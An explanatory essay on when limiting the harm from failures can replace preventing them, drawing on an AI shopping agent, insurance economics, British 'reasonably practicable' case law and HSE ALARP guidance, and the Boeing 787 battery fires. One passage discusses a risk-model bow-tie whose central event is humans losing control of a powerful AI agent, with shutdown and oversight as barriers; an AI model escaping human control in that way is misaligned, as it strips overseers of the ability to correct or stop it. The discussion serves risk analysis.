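# When limiting the damage from AI failures can substitute for preventing them

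## Making failures rarer and making them less harmful

Developers of AI systems, like anyone who runs a system that can fail, can reduce the risk by making failures rarer or by making each one less harmful. Suppose an AI shopping assistant orders a $100 coat in the wrong size. The assistant is an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. Its developer can train it to read size charts more reliably. Or the developer can restrict it to shops with free returns, so that after a wrong order the user only has to take the coat to the post office. If returns are easy enough, the developer may doubt that the extra training is worth paying for.

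Consumer software has long relied on making mistakes easy to undo. *Build the Undo First* (Safahi, 2026) gives the examples of the undo key, the trash folder that keeps deleted files for a month, and email services that let users recall a message for a few seconds. Agents also take actions with effects outside the document, which Safahi places on a scale from fully reversible to permanent. Returnable purchases, bookings with a cancellation fee and disputed payments fall in between. Purchases still can't always be reversed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what each party to a transaction saw, which is useful evidence in a dispute, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that the protocol does not help when the agent buys something its user did not approve. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections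 as murky.

### Basic terms

Likelihood is how probable or frequent a failure is, and severity is how much harm it does if it happens. Risk combines the two, and *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), warns that the concept makes no sense without both. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies the same definition to AI. When both are numbers, analysts usually multiply them for each possible outcome and add up the results to get the expected loss.

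Prevention is any measure that lowers the likelihood of a failure, and damage limitation is any measure that lowers its severity without changing its likelihood. A damage limit is a claim about the most harm a failure can do with damage limitation in place. Engineers usually call damage limitation "mitigation", and *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) reserves that word for functions that reduce severity alone. AI developers and policymakers use it more loosely. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, "risk mitigation" covers any control that reduces a risk, so a developer's list of mitigations may include no damage limitation. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) recommends quantitative models of AI risk partly because they show whether a given mitigation acts on likelihood or severity.

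Residual risk is the risk that remains after all measures have been taken. According to HSE's guide, it never reaches zero unless the activity stops. Some experts expect considerable residual risk from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgments from 272 experts on 24 risks. When the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective efforts by companies and governments, their mean severity ratings fell by only 0.36 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, and every risk still had an estimated probability of catastrophe by 2030 of at least 5%. These are opinions, not measured frequencies, but they suggest that few specialists expect ordinary measures to eliminate the risks.

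### The bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers often draw prevention and damage limitation on a single diagram shaped like a bow tie. The knot is the event, the moment when someone loses control of a hazard. Lines run from the causes on the left through the preventive barriers to the event, then fan out to the right through the damage-limiting barriers to the possible outcomes. DASA's *Chapter 14 Annex D*, the bow-tie guide of Australia's defence aviation regulator, describes the diagram as a fault tree (which traces an event back to its causes) joined to an event tree (which traces it forward to its consequences).

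For the shopping assistant, the causes might be a vague request, a misread web page or a fraudulent listing. Better training and a list of approved shops are preventive barriers. The event is an unwanted order. Cancellation before dispatch, the return window and the card issuer's dispute process are on the right, followed by the outcomes, which range from a wasted afternoon to the loss of $100.

The event in the middle usually comes before any accident. DASA's example is an engine failure, which leaves the crew time to recover. The analyst chooses which event to put at the knot, and that choice determines whether a barrier counts as prevention or damage limitation. Suppose the assistant asks its user to confirm each order. That step is prevention if the event is "the assistant places a wrong order", but damage limitation if the event is "the assistant picks the wrong coat". Anyone who says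 that damage limitation has replaced prevention therefore has to specify which event counts as the failure.

DASA also sets conditions for a barrier. It must detect the problem, decide and act, so a smoke detector counts when it triggers a suppression system but not on its own. It must be independent of the event it guards against, so a system that runs on engine power cannot protect against engine failure. Someone must also be able to check that it works.

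The independence condition is hard to meet for AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contains a sample bow-tie whose central event is humans losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. Its preventive barriers include limits on computing power and tests for anomalous behavior. The barriers meant to limit harm after the event are an internationally coordinated shutdown, a pre-planned incident response and human-in-the-loop oversight. It is doubtful that the human oversight meets DASA's standard, because it depends on the control that humans have already lost.

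Developers of ordinary products also have trouble with the right-hand side of the bow-tie. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) asked 35 IBM developers to draw a bow-tie for one risk of their own agent product. The developers lacked mature controls for containing such risks and often fell back on making the agent less autonomous or giving it simpler goals. They also had no reliable way to assess whether their controls worked. All 35 worked for one company, though on different product teams.

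### Why each kind of measure devalues the other

If an order goes wrong with probability *p* and causes a loss *L* when it does, the expected loss per order is *pL*. Reducing the probability by *a* saves *aL*, so prevention saves less when losses are small. Reducing the loss by *b* saves *pb*, so damage limitation saves less when failures are rare. Doing both saves *aL* + *pb* − *ab*, which is *ab* less than the sum of the separate savings.

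The basic economic case for substituting damage limitation for prevention is that reducing the harm from each failure also reduces the savings from preventing failures. Suppose 2% of an AI shopping assistant's orders go wrong and each wrong order costs $100, for an expected loss of $2 an order. Training that halves the error rate would save $1 an order, so it is worth buying at 50 cents an order. Now suppose the developer first restricts the assistant to shops with easy returns, so that a wrong order costs only $10. The expected loss falls to 20 cents an order, and the same training would save only 10 cents, which is less than it costs.

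This conclusion depends on the $10 figure. If shops refuse half the returns, the average loss from a wrong order is $55, training saves 55 cents an order, and the developer should buy the training after all. The algebra also assumes that each measure changes only one factor. Users who know that returns are easy may stop checking their orders, so a measure that lowers *L* may also raise *p*.

### Self-protection, self-insurance and market insurance

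The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker gave the choice its standard treatment in a 1972 article, "Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection". They call spending that lowers the probability of a loss "self-protection" and spending that lowers its size "self-insurance". Market insurance is a policy that pays out after the loss. Ehrlich and Yin (2012), in *The Problem of the Uninsured*, give examples from health. Diet and exercise are self-protection, while early detection is self-insurance because it makes an illness less severe. They also count medical savings accounts as self-insurance. These accounts reduce the financial impact of an illness but not its severity, so the economists' category is somewhat wider than damage limitation.

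Self-insurance and market insurance are substitutes in this theory because both help someone who has suffered the loss. A person with a good sprinkler system needs less fire insurance. Self-protection and self-insurance are also substitutes. Ehrlich and Yin show that, for a given amount of market insurance, people who get better at preventing a loss spend less on reducing its size, which is consistent with the *pL* algebra.

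Self-protection and market insurance can be complements or substitutes, depending on whether the insurer can observe the customer's precautions. An insurer that observes them can charge careful customers less, so insurance rewards prevention and the two are complements. If the insurer cannot observe them, the premium stays the same whatever the customer does, and the customer has less reason to prevent a loss because the policy makes it less harmful to them. Economists call this moral hazard, and the blog Healthcare Economist quotes Ehrlich and Becker on the point.

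Ehrlich and Becker assumed that an accident can cause only one size of loss. But Bourgeon and Picard (2026), in *Self-insurance and market insurance substitutability*, let the loss vary and find that self-insurance and market insurance can be complements when the insurer's markup is high and self-insurance does little to reduce the largest losses. Someone whose damage limitation handles only small failures may therefore still want insurance against large ones.

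### When equal expected losses are not equal

Expected loss is an average, and people reasonably care about more than averages. In *The economics of self-protection*, Peter (2024) describes a person with wealth of 200 who faces a 65% chance of losing 100. The person can pay 30 in advance to cut that chance to 35%. The table adds a damage-limiting measure that costs the same and reduces expected loss by the same amount.

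| | Chance of loss | Size of loss | Average final wealth | Standard deviation | Worst final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 65% | 100 | 135 | 48 | 100 |
| Prevention, costing 30 | 35% | 100 | 135 | 48 | 70 |
| Damage limitation, costing 30 | 65% | 54 | 135 | 26 | 116 |

Prevention doesn't change the average or the spread, but it makes the worst case worse, because the unlucky person pays 30 and still loses 100. This is why, as Peter explains, more cautious people do not always spend more on prevention. Damage limitation halves the spread and improves the worst case. Ehrlich and Yin state the general rule that when both measures reduce expected loss equally, reducing the size of the loss lowers the variance more. The advantage disappears if the damage limit fails, because the person then ends up with 70, as in the worst case under prevention.

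The worst case matters most when it would ruin whoever bears it. A certain loss of $10,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million have the same expected value. A firm with $1 million can pay $10,000 every year for decades, but a $10 million loss would bankrupt it, leaving no later years in which to make up the loss. Halving the probability of that loss would halve the expected loss but leave ruin possible, whereas the firm could survive if the loss were reduced to $500,000. The average loss is also hard to estimate when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the total.

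One remedy is to divide outcomes into bands of severity and set a tolerable frequency for each band. Jahanian describes this as an alternative to comparing total expected loss with a single tolerable total. With separate bands, a large reduction in minor failures cannot offset a small increase in disastrous ones. Caputo and colleagues sketch a similar approach for AI, in which a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable but a 5% chance might not, while much higher probabilities of trivial harm would be acceptable.

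Irreversible losses raise a different difficulty, because a payout afterwards does not count as limiting the damage. Cook and Graham (1977), in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection*, call a possession irreplaceable if its owner can find no equivalent on the market, or would not pay the price of one. Their examples include family snapshots, good health and the life of a spouse or child. They define compensation as the smallest payment that would leave the owner as well off as before, and for a death there may be no such sum. They also show that a sensible, risk-averse person will usually buy less than full insurance on something irreplaceable, even at a fair price. Insurance is useful for moving money to the situation in which an extra dollar does the most good, and an extra dollar may do little for someone who has lost a child. Low insurance cover therefore doesn't mean that the loss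 would be small. Making a second copy of the snapshots beforehand does limit the damage if the originals are lost.

Finally, expected loss does not show who bears the loss. The user of a shopping assistant chose to use it and enjoys the convenience, but an agent can also harm strangers who neither chose it nor benefit from it. Peter's survey covers work by Annette Hofmann showing that people spend too little on prevention when some of the benefit goes to others. Caputo and colleagues note that, where regulators have not stepped in, AI companies decide which levels of risk are acceptable, although society as a whole bears the risk. British workplace safety law helps counter this tendency by excusing an employer from a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

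### Lowering a loss, moving it and capping it

A measure can reduce one party's loss without reducing the total loss to everyone affected, including the user, the shop, the insurer and any bystanders. If the shop takes back the wrong coat and resells it, the total falls, and the return policy has limited the damage. If the shop has to throw the coat away, the policy has only moved the $100 loss from the user to the shop. Insurance likewise moves a loss from the policyholder to everyone who pays premiums.

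Shifting a loss away from the people who could prevent it can weaken prevention on a large scale. Simon Field, of the British Home Office, estimated that car theft cost the United States $6 billion in 1985, or about $45 per car per year. Based on those figures, spending a few hundred dollars per car on built-in security would have been worthwhile. But owners had very little reason to do so, because they bore most of the cost through insurance premiums and government spending rather than as losses of their own. Field concluded that the government should require the security features.

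A liability cap limits what the responsible party must pay but does not reduce the harm. Suppose the shopping assistant's terms of service limit its developer's liability to $20 per order. If the assistant buys the wrong $100 coat and the shop will not take it back, the loss is still $100, of which the developer pays $20 and the user $80. In the notation used above, a cap of *K* reduces the developer's expected cost from *pL* to *pK* whenever the loss exceeds the cap. Preventing an error is then worth only *K* to the developer, although it is worth *L* to the developer and the user together. The $20 cap therefore reduces the developer's cost and weakens its motive for prevention as much as limiting the damage itself to $20 would, but it leaves the user with the other $80 of the loss.

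## Edwards v National Coal Board and the duty to do what is reasonably practicable

British law sets how much employers must do to prevent harm at work, rather than leaving the decision to them. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer commits a crime if it fails to ensure its employees' safety or exposes other people to risk, unless it has done everything "reasonably practicable" to prevent this. Parliament had already used that phrase in mining and factory statutes for decades, and lawyers still take its meaning from Edwards v National Coal Board, a 1949 case about a fall of rock.

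### The fall at Marine Colliery

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground road when a large section of its side came away and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a patch of hard, slippery material that does not bind to the rock around it. This one was a fossilized tree, and inspecting the wall would not have revealed it.

The claim for his death relied on the Coal Mines Act 1911. According to CASCAIDr's short case note, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the Act imposed an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. A mine owner could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable.

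The owner was the National Coal Board, which had taken over the country's mines less than a year earlier. It argued that there had been no sign that this stretch of road was dangerous. Guarding against defects nobody could see, it said, would mean propping or lining every road in every mine, including the safe ones, which would be an impossible burden. The claimant's lawyers argued that cost was irrelevant and that the exception covered only unforeseen accidents and unauthorized interference. The trial judge sided with the Board.

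All three judges in the Court of Appeal found against the Board, though none held that cost was irrelevant. The Board lost because it had to prove its excuse and had brought almost no evidence. It had not shown how large the risk was or what the timbering would cost, either for this road or for its mines as a whole. The road was only 400 yards long, and about half of it already had supports. According to CASCAIDr, the Board's officials had never considered whether supporting this road was reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Tucker suggested that the Board might have defended itself by showing that it had a program for securing all its roads in order of priority and could not have reached this one in time.

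The judges disagreed about which roads to count. Lord Justice Singleton looked only at the road where Edwards died, while Lord Justice Asquith was willing to consider either that road or all of the Board's mines. The choice probably mattered less than the Board supposed. As the claimant's lawyers pointed out, supporting every road multiplies the number of miners protected as well as the cost.

### Asquith's computation

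Later courts and regulators took their definition of "reasonably practicable" from Asquith's judgment, and HSE still quotes it. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The owner must make this assessment before any accident, based on what it knows or should know at the time.

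Asquith built on a 1938 opinion by Lord Atkin in *Coltness Iron v Sharp*. An engineer had removed the guard from some machinery for a few minutes to test a repair, and a mine worker put his hand into it. Atkin thought that the time, trouble and expense of any other protection were out of proportion to such a brief danger. Asquith added the word "gross" to this idea of disproportion. Statutes that say "practicable" without "reasonably" are stricter, because courts read them as requiring every feasible precaution, whatever it costs.

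HSE treats the test as a presumption in favor of safety. The employer must adopt a measure unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate, so a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than it is worth. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1m to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously out of proportion, but spending £1m to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. The costs are equal and HSE leaves out likelihood, so the answers differ only because of the severity of the harm.

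In the notation of the previous section, a preventive measure that lowers the probability of an accident by *a* saves *aL*. Under Asquith's test, the employer must buy it unless it costs more than *k* × *aL*, where *k* is the multiple at which a disproportion becomes gross. If *k* is high, the employer must do much more prevention than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require. But an employer that halves *L*, the harm from each accident, also halves the most that the law can make it spend on preventing one. Asquith's wording does not rule this out, because he weighs risk as a single quantity, however the employer has reduced it.

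### How later courts applied the test

Five years after Edwards, in *Marshall v Gotham Co. Ld* (1954), the House of Lords ruled for an employer on very similar facts. A roof fall had killed a miner. The cause was "slickenside", a geological fault that nobody knew how to detect beforehand. The company had tested its roofs by tapping them but had not propped them. Lord Mance of the UK Supreme Court later listed Lord Reid's reasons for excusing the company. The danger was very rare, and propping would have been a considerable but not prohibitive expense. Props would not have given anything like complete protection, and they would have given the miners a false sense of security. Another of the judges, Lord Keith, doubted that the proportion between risk and sacrifice could settle every case. Marshall therefore allowed courts to consider how well a measure works and how people respond to it, as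 well as what it costs.

In 2005 the European Commission argued that the British phrase "reasonably practicable" unlawfully weakened the duty that a 1989 European directive placed on employers. The directive required them to ensure safety "in every aspect related to the work", and its preamble stated that safety should not be subordinate to purely economic considerations. The British government replied that the excuse was narrow, because an employer had to show gross disproportion and the courts ignored the employer's financial position when they judged it. The government also defended criminal penalties on the ground that employers can insure themselves against paying damages, which weakens the deterrent, a problem economists call moral hazard.

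In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice ruled against the Commission. It held that the directive did not make employers liable for accidents that were not their fault. On the scope of the duty, it held only that the Commission had not proved its case, so it did not endorse gross disproportion. The Commission had conceded that employers need not provide a risk-free workplace, and that an employer might reasonably find some risks too small to need any prevention. But it wanted such an employer to remain responsible if an accident happened anyway. That rule would have preserved much of the motive for prevention that a cost test removes, because the employer would have borne the loss whenever its estimate was wrong.

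The next dispute was about hindsight. Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory, where until 1989 her employer exposed her to noise that damaged her hearing. The noise was between 85 and 90 decibels, averaged over an eight-hour day, and a 1972 government code of practice had recommended a limit of 90 decibels. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held by three to two that her employer had not broken the law. It reasoned that what is safe and what is reasonably practicable depend on general knowledge and standards at the time, and that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. Two larger companies that had understood the danger by the beginning of 1983 could not rely on it for as long. The dissenting judges thought that all the employers should have known enough by the late 1970s, and that ear protection would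 not have cost much.

Baker also left the meaning of "gross" less settled than HSE's guidance suggests. The Court of Appeal had said that an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is at least substantially disproportionate. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Mance called this "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only what is reasonably practicable. His remark does not bind later courts because he had already decided the case on other grounds. If they adopted it, *k* would fall toward 1, and employers could lawfully refuse many measures of both kinds that HSE now expects.

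The burden of proof is more settled. The House of Lords held in 1967 that the employer must prove that a precaution was not reasonably practicable, and section 40 of the 1974 Act applies the same rule to prosecutions. The employee or prosecutor must first show a lack of safety or a real risk. An operator that wants to rely on damage limitation must therefore bring evidence that it works.

In August 2011 the Court of Appeal considered foreseeability in two prosecutions that it decided together. The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine* recounts how a worker at Tangerine Confectionery's sweet factory reached into a machine to clear one of its regular blockages, and the machine restarted and killed him. In the other case, an agency worker was picking litter beside a main road for the waste company Veolia while a Veolia employee drove a van slowly behind him. A lorry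 hit the van, which ran into the litter-picker and killed him. Tangerine's lawyers argued that nobody could have foreseen a worker inexplicably ignoring the instruction to isolate the machine. The court upheld both convictions. McManus and Balysz (2011) explain in *Sweet tangerine* that the danger, such as a worker being crushed, has to be foreseeable, but the exact sequence of events does not. Lord Justice Hughes said that employers have a duty "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious".

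The offense is exposing people to risk, so an employer can commit it even if luck or a quick rescue prevents injury or limits it. But severity still matters to the defense. Veal's *Controlled risks* quotes Hughes, who listed the gravity of any injury among the main considerations in deciding what is reasonably practicable. Dependable damage limitation can therefore reduce what the employer must do to prevent accidents, provided the employer established beforehand how grave an injury could be.

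### Bands of tolerability and the proportion factor

The courts have never put a number on "gross", but HSE came closer to one in guidance for its inspectors. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, published in 2001, divides risks into three bands by a person's chance of being killed in a year. Industry uses the document widely, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. HSE regards a risk as unacceptable above about 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and as "broadly acceptable" below about 1 in a million. Between those levels, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP.

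For the middle band, HSE's inspectors could divide a measure's cost by the monetary value of its benefit to get a "proportion factor". This requires a value for each death averted, which reflects the worth of small reductions in many people's risks, not the price of any particular life. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites, used about £1.65m, a 2008 figure. At that value, a £3.3m measure that would avert one death has a factor of 2.

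The factor at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate rises with the risk. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a companion document from the division that regulated hazardous installations, set it at 1 or possibly 2 near the bottom of the middle band, and at 10 or more at the boundary with unacceptable risk. The COMAH guidance was more hesitant, reporting that somebody had suggested 10 as an upper value and that the way the factor rises was "still unclear". HSE has withdrawn both documents.

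Outside the middle band, simpler rules replace the test. Operators must reduce an unacceptable risk almost regardless of cost. For a broadly acceptable risk, the COMAH guidance set the factor at zero. An operator that follows good practice there need not add anything, although it should at least consider obvious and cheap improvements. A damage limit that moves a risk from just above the middle band's lower boundary to just below it therefore reduces the value of further prevention and also removes most of the operator's duty to consider it.

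Bands based on one person's risk can miss accidents that kill many people at once. A possible toxic release might give each of 10,000 neighbors only a tiny chance of death and still be a catastrophe if it happened. HSE calls the risk of such accidents "societal risk" and told inspectors to give it weight, although it added in its COMAH guidance that it would not enforce reductions in purely societal risks. HSE had also experimented with indexes that give large accidents more weight than their share of expected deaths. On such an index, halving the deaths per accident is worth more than halving the number of accidents. After researchers questioned this weighting, HSE preferred to count only expected deaths, which makes the two reductions equally valuable.

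### A worked example

Suppose a chemical plant will run for 30 years, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a major accident that would kill 10 people. Over the plant's life, the expected number of accidents is 0.03 and the expected number of deaths is 0.3. At £1.65m per death, without discounting future years, the expected loss is £495,000.

Halving the frequency of accidents would save £247,500, and so would halving the number of deaths in each one, perhaps by moving offices away from the reactor. If the ten people are workers who are always on site, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying every year. That is the upper limit for a worker, so a factor of 10 applies, and the operator must pay up to £2,475,000 for either improvement. A second cooling system that halves the frequency of accidents and costs £2m, for example, is compulsory.

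Now suppose that the operator moves the offices first, so that an accident would kill five people.

| | Expected deaths in 30 years | Expected loss | Saving from halving the frequency | Most the operator must pay for that, at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten deaths per accident | 0.30 | £495,000 | £247,500 | £2,475,000 |
| Five deaths per accident | 0.15 | £247,500 | £123,750 | £1,237,500 |

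The cooling system still costs £2m and still halves the frequency of accidents, but the operator no longer has to install it because its proportion factor has risen from about 8 to about 16. Limiting the damage from accidents has therefore reduced the operator's duty to prevent them, and the plant will have twice as many as it would with the cooling system.

Keeping the factor at 10 understates the effect of the damage-limiting measure, which also lowers each worker's average risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 a year. That is inside the middle band, where the factor should be lower. At a factor of 5, the operator would have to spend at most £618,750 on halving the frequency, a quarter of the original amount, because the measure reduces both the benefit of prevention and the weighting in its favor.

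This may be the right result, because with the offices moved, the cooling system would cost almost £27m for each death averted, and the operator could probably save more lives by spending the money elsewhere. But the result depends heavily on uncertain figures. HSE warned that estimates of how often accidents happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true frequency is once in 100 years, the cooling system is worth £1,237,500 even after the offices have moved, and a disproportion factor of only 2 would make it compulsory.

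The estimated number of deaths can also be wrong. Suppose the five lives are saved by an alarm and an evacuation rather than by the location of the offices, and all ten people die if the evacuation fails. At a factor of 10, the £2m cooling system becomes compulsory again only if the evacuation fails in more than about 60% of accidents. A £1.4m measure that prevented accidents equally well would become compulsory again if the evacuation failed in more than about 13%. The closer a preventive measure is to being compulsory, the stronger the evidence has to be that the damage will be limited.

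The example also counts only deaths. HSE's inspectors had to subtract the operator's own savings, such as lower plant replacement costs, from the cost of a measure. If the accident would destroy equipment worth £100m, halving its frequency saves the operator an expected £1.5m over 30 years. The net cost of the cooling system is then £500,000, so the system is still compulsory after the offices have moved. Damage limitation substitutes for prevention only for the kinds of harm it limits, and moving the offices protects the people in them but not the reactor.

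### Rules that rank the measures

Besides making the computation, British employers must follow the principles in Schedule 1 of the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 when they take safety measures. These principles are copied from the 1989 directive, whose text the European Court of Justice set out in its 2007 judgment. The first is to avoid risks, followed by evaluating the risks that cannot be avoided and combating risks at source. Later principles include replacing the dangerous with the less dangerous and giving collective protection priority over individual protection. The last is to give workers instructions.

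If the operator of the chemical plant works through its options in that order, it considers the cooling system while an accident would still kill ten people, and must buy the system. When it then considers moving the offices, halving the deaths is worth £123,750, so it must also move them if the work costs less than £1,237,500. If the move costs £1m, the operator must do both when it considers prevention first, but only one when it considers damage limitation first. The ranking therefore affects what the operator must do, because it determines the order in which the operator weighs the cost of each measure against its benefit.

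However, it does not always put prevention ahead of damage limitation. A factory that replaces a toxic solvent with a milder one will have just as many spills, but each will do less harm. The principles favor this kind of damage limitation. They rank protection lower when it leaves the hazard as it was and relies on equipment or people to respond correctly, so the evacuation in the example ranks below the milder solvent, although both reduce severity. Shrinking a hazard can also shift it to someone else. In an HSE example, a site stores a dangerous substance in drums instead of one large tank. A leak then threatens fewer neighbors, but the workers who have to change the drums face more risk, which the operator must subtract from the benefit.

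Nuclear regulation similarly puts eliminating the hazard first, then reducing it, then controlling it or mitigating its effects. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) combines this order with the tolerability of risk, which it treats as central to its framework for decisions. "Reducing" again covers both making a hazard smaller and making an accident rarer.

Some rules impose both duties separately. The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, or COMAH, require operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and to limit their consequences. Read literally, this does not allow an operator to limit the consequences instead of preventing the accident. But the HSE guidance interpreted "all measures necessary" as equivalent to ALARP, so the computation still applies, and a preventive measure is no longer "necessary"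 once its cost has become grossly disproportionate.

A rule for woodworking factories, which Lord Mance described in the UK Supreme Court's decision on Mrs Baker's claim, was harder to avoid. From 1974, if workers were likely to face 90 decibels over an eight-hour day, the employer had to reduce the noise as far as was reasonably practicable and also provide ear protectors. Providing ear protectors did not excuse the employer from reducing the noise, and the duty to provide them had no exception for cost.

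### Does the ranking solve the problem?

At the design stage, the ranking and HSE's other rules largely stop the operator from moving the offices first and then avoiding the cooling system by claiming that little risk remains. In its companion document, HSE told inspectors to compare every option, and every combination of options, with the same starting point. From a starting point of ten deaths, the cooling system is compulsory at £2m and moving the offices is compulsory at £1m. Doing both would cut the expected loss by three-quarters, or £371,250, so at a factor of 10 the operator must pay up to £3,712,500 for the pair. Together they cost £3m, so the operator must do both.

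Good practice provides a second safeguard. HSE expects operators to follow it as a minimum, whatever their own risk estimates show. If chemical plants of a certain type normally have a second cooling system, an operator cannot justify omitting it on the grounds that an accident would kill only five people. The safeguard is weaker for new technologies, including AI models, because there may be no established practice to follow. In such cases, HSE advises operators to follow whatever good practice exists and then return to comparing risk and sacrifice, which is where the problem arose.

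The ranking is less helpful for a plant that already exists. Suppose the plant's offices have always been at a safe distance, and an engineer invents the £2m cooling system ten years after the plant opens. The plant as it stands is then the natural starting point, and HSE accepts that a measure may be reasonably practicable for a new plant but not for an old one. Schedule 1 governs how an employer chooses its measures, not how much it must spend, so it cannot require the employer to install a system that the computation has shown it need not install.

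An operator might also try to remove prevention it already has. Suppose the plant has moved its offices and also has the second cooling system, which now needs a £2m overhaul. If the plant had 30 years of operation left, scrapping the system would save £2m and add £123,750 to the expected loss. The operator could argue that this saving is grossly disproportionate to the added risk. Safety specialists call this argument "reverse ALARP", and regulators object to it. HSE told inspectors that the law rules out accepting a less protected but significantly cheaper option, and that inspectors should let operators relax controls only in exceptional cases.

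The objection has the awkward result that two plants with the same offices, hazard and £2m bill can have different duties, because one already has the cooling system and the other never did. The case for treating them differently is partly practical. An operator that has run a safeguard for years has shown that it can afford to, and it has a strong interest in estimates that would let it stop. If inspectors routinely accepted arguments based on such estimates, each new measure to limit damage could become a reason to remove some prevention, and an error in the estimated severity would matter more each time.

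HSE's exceptions are also wider than the objection implies. Inspectors could accept weaker controls if far fewer people were at risk, as they would be once the offices were moved. HSE also lets an employer that has gone beyond its legal duty reduce its controls to what is ALARP. The law therefore allows damage limitation to replace prevention, even in an existing plant. The operator must prove the lower severity in advance, weight the comparison toward safety and normally follow good practice whatever the result.

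The ranking therefore solves the problem of operators doing the sums in a convenient order, but it does not correct a mistaken damage limit. An operator can rank its measures correctly and still believe that an accident would kill five people when it would kill fifty. A rule that requires both kinds of measure, like the one for woodworking factories, protects better against that mistake, but it makes some employers pay for prevention they do not need.

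### The guidance under review

Much of the guidance behind these rules is changing. In June 2025 HSE announced that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 and had only minor updates in 2003. It was also moving the three-band framework to new web pages, with "no intent to change the principles". In the nuclear sector, a set of ALARP principles appeared in November 2025, and a draft revision of the safety assessment principles, which inspectors use to judge nuclear plants, followed in 2026.

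The employer's duty comes from the 1974 Act and the case law, so withdrawing or rewriting guidance does not change it. But with the two older documents gone, an operator can no longer cite a factor of 10 as HSE's working rule. HSE's general guide offers "no simple formula" and leaves how large a disproportion must be to count as gross to judgment.

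## The Boeing 787 battery, contained before its cause was known

Weighing a precaution against the risk it removes requires estimating how often the failure will happen. In January 2013, two lithium-ion batteries on Boeing 787 airliners failed within nine days, a rate hundreds of times higher than Boeing had estimated. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, grounded the American 787s and let them fly again in April. Investigators still did not know why the batteries had failed, and they never found out. Boeing had made changes to reduce failures, but without a known cause nobody could be sure they would work. It had also put each battery in a sealed steel box vented to the outside of the airplane.

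### Two failures in nine days

The first failure happened on the ground in Boston on January 7. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 after the passengers and crew had left. A mechanic opened an equipment bay and saw two three-inch flames at the front of the battery that starts the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small engine in the tail that generates electricity. Firefighters took about 80 minutes to get the battery out, and one of them suffered a minor burn. The airplane had flown only 169 hours.

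On January 16 an All Nippon Airways 787 was climbing through 32,000 feet when its pilots received a battery warning and smelled burning. They landed at Takamatsu 20 minutes later, and four of the 137 people aboard were slightly injured during the evacuation. The airplane's main battery, which provides backup power in flight and is the same model as the APU battery, had failed. The Japan Transport Safety Board found heavy damage to the battery but no fire.

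Both Japanese airlines stopped flying their 787s, and the FAA issued its grounding order the same day. Operators had to show that the batteries were safe before flying again (International Airport Review, *FAA statement*, 2013). Other countries followed, grounding the world's fleet of 50 airplanes.

### Thermal runaway

Each battery has eight cells, which contain a flammable liquid and together store about 2.2 kilowatt-hours. Inside a cell, a thin plastic separator keeps the positive and negative electrodes apart. If something breaches the separator, current flows directly between the electrodes and heats the cell. The heat melts more of the separator and starts chemical reactions that release more heat. This process is called thermal runaway. In a laboratory test for the NTSB, a short circuit heated a cell from 77°F to about 150°F in five seconds and to about 500°F in 27 seconds. As pressure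 builds inside the cell, it bursts a disc in the cell's side, releasing hot gas and liquid.

One venting cell can set off its neighbors. The Japan Transport Safety Board concluded that the first cell in the Takamatsu battery very likely swelled until it touched a metal brace. A large current then flowed through the battery box, and the resulting electric arcs helped the thermal runaway spread. In the Boston battery, it spread to all eight cells.

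### An estimate based on zero failures

Before the FAA certified the 787, Boeing estimated that a battery would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. By January 16 the fleet had flown 51,662 hours and two batteries had vented, or one in about 26,000 hours. That is roughly 390 times the estimated rate. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more ventings in that time would have been about 1 in 75,000.

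The estimate came from GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries. It had about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design in service and knew of no failures among them. The failure rate can be above zero even when no failures have been recorded, so engineers calculate the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record. With no failures in *T* hours, the standard formula is −ln(1 − *C*)/*T*, where *C* is the chosen confidence level. GS Yuasa used 60%, which gives 0.92/*T*. The Japan Transport Safety Board thought it should have used 90% or 95%. But 95% gives 3.0/*T*, only about three times as high, so the confidence level explains little of a 390-fold error.

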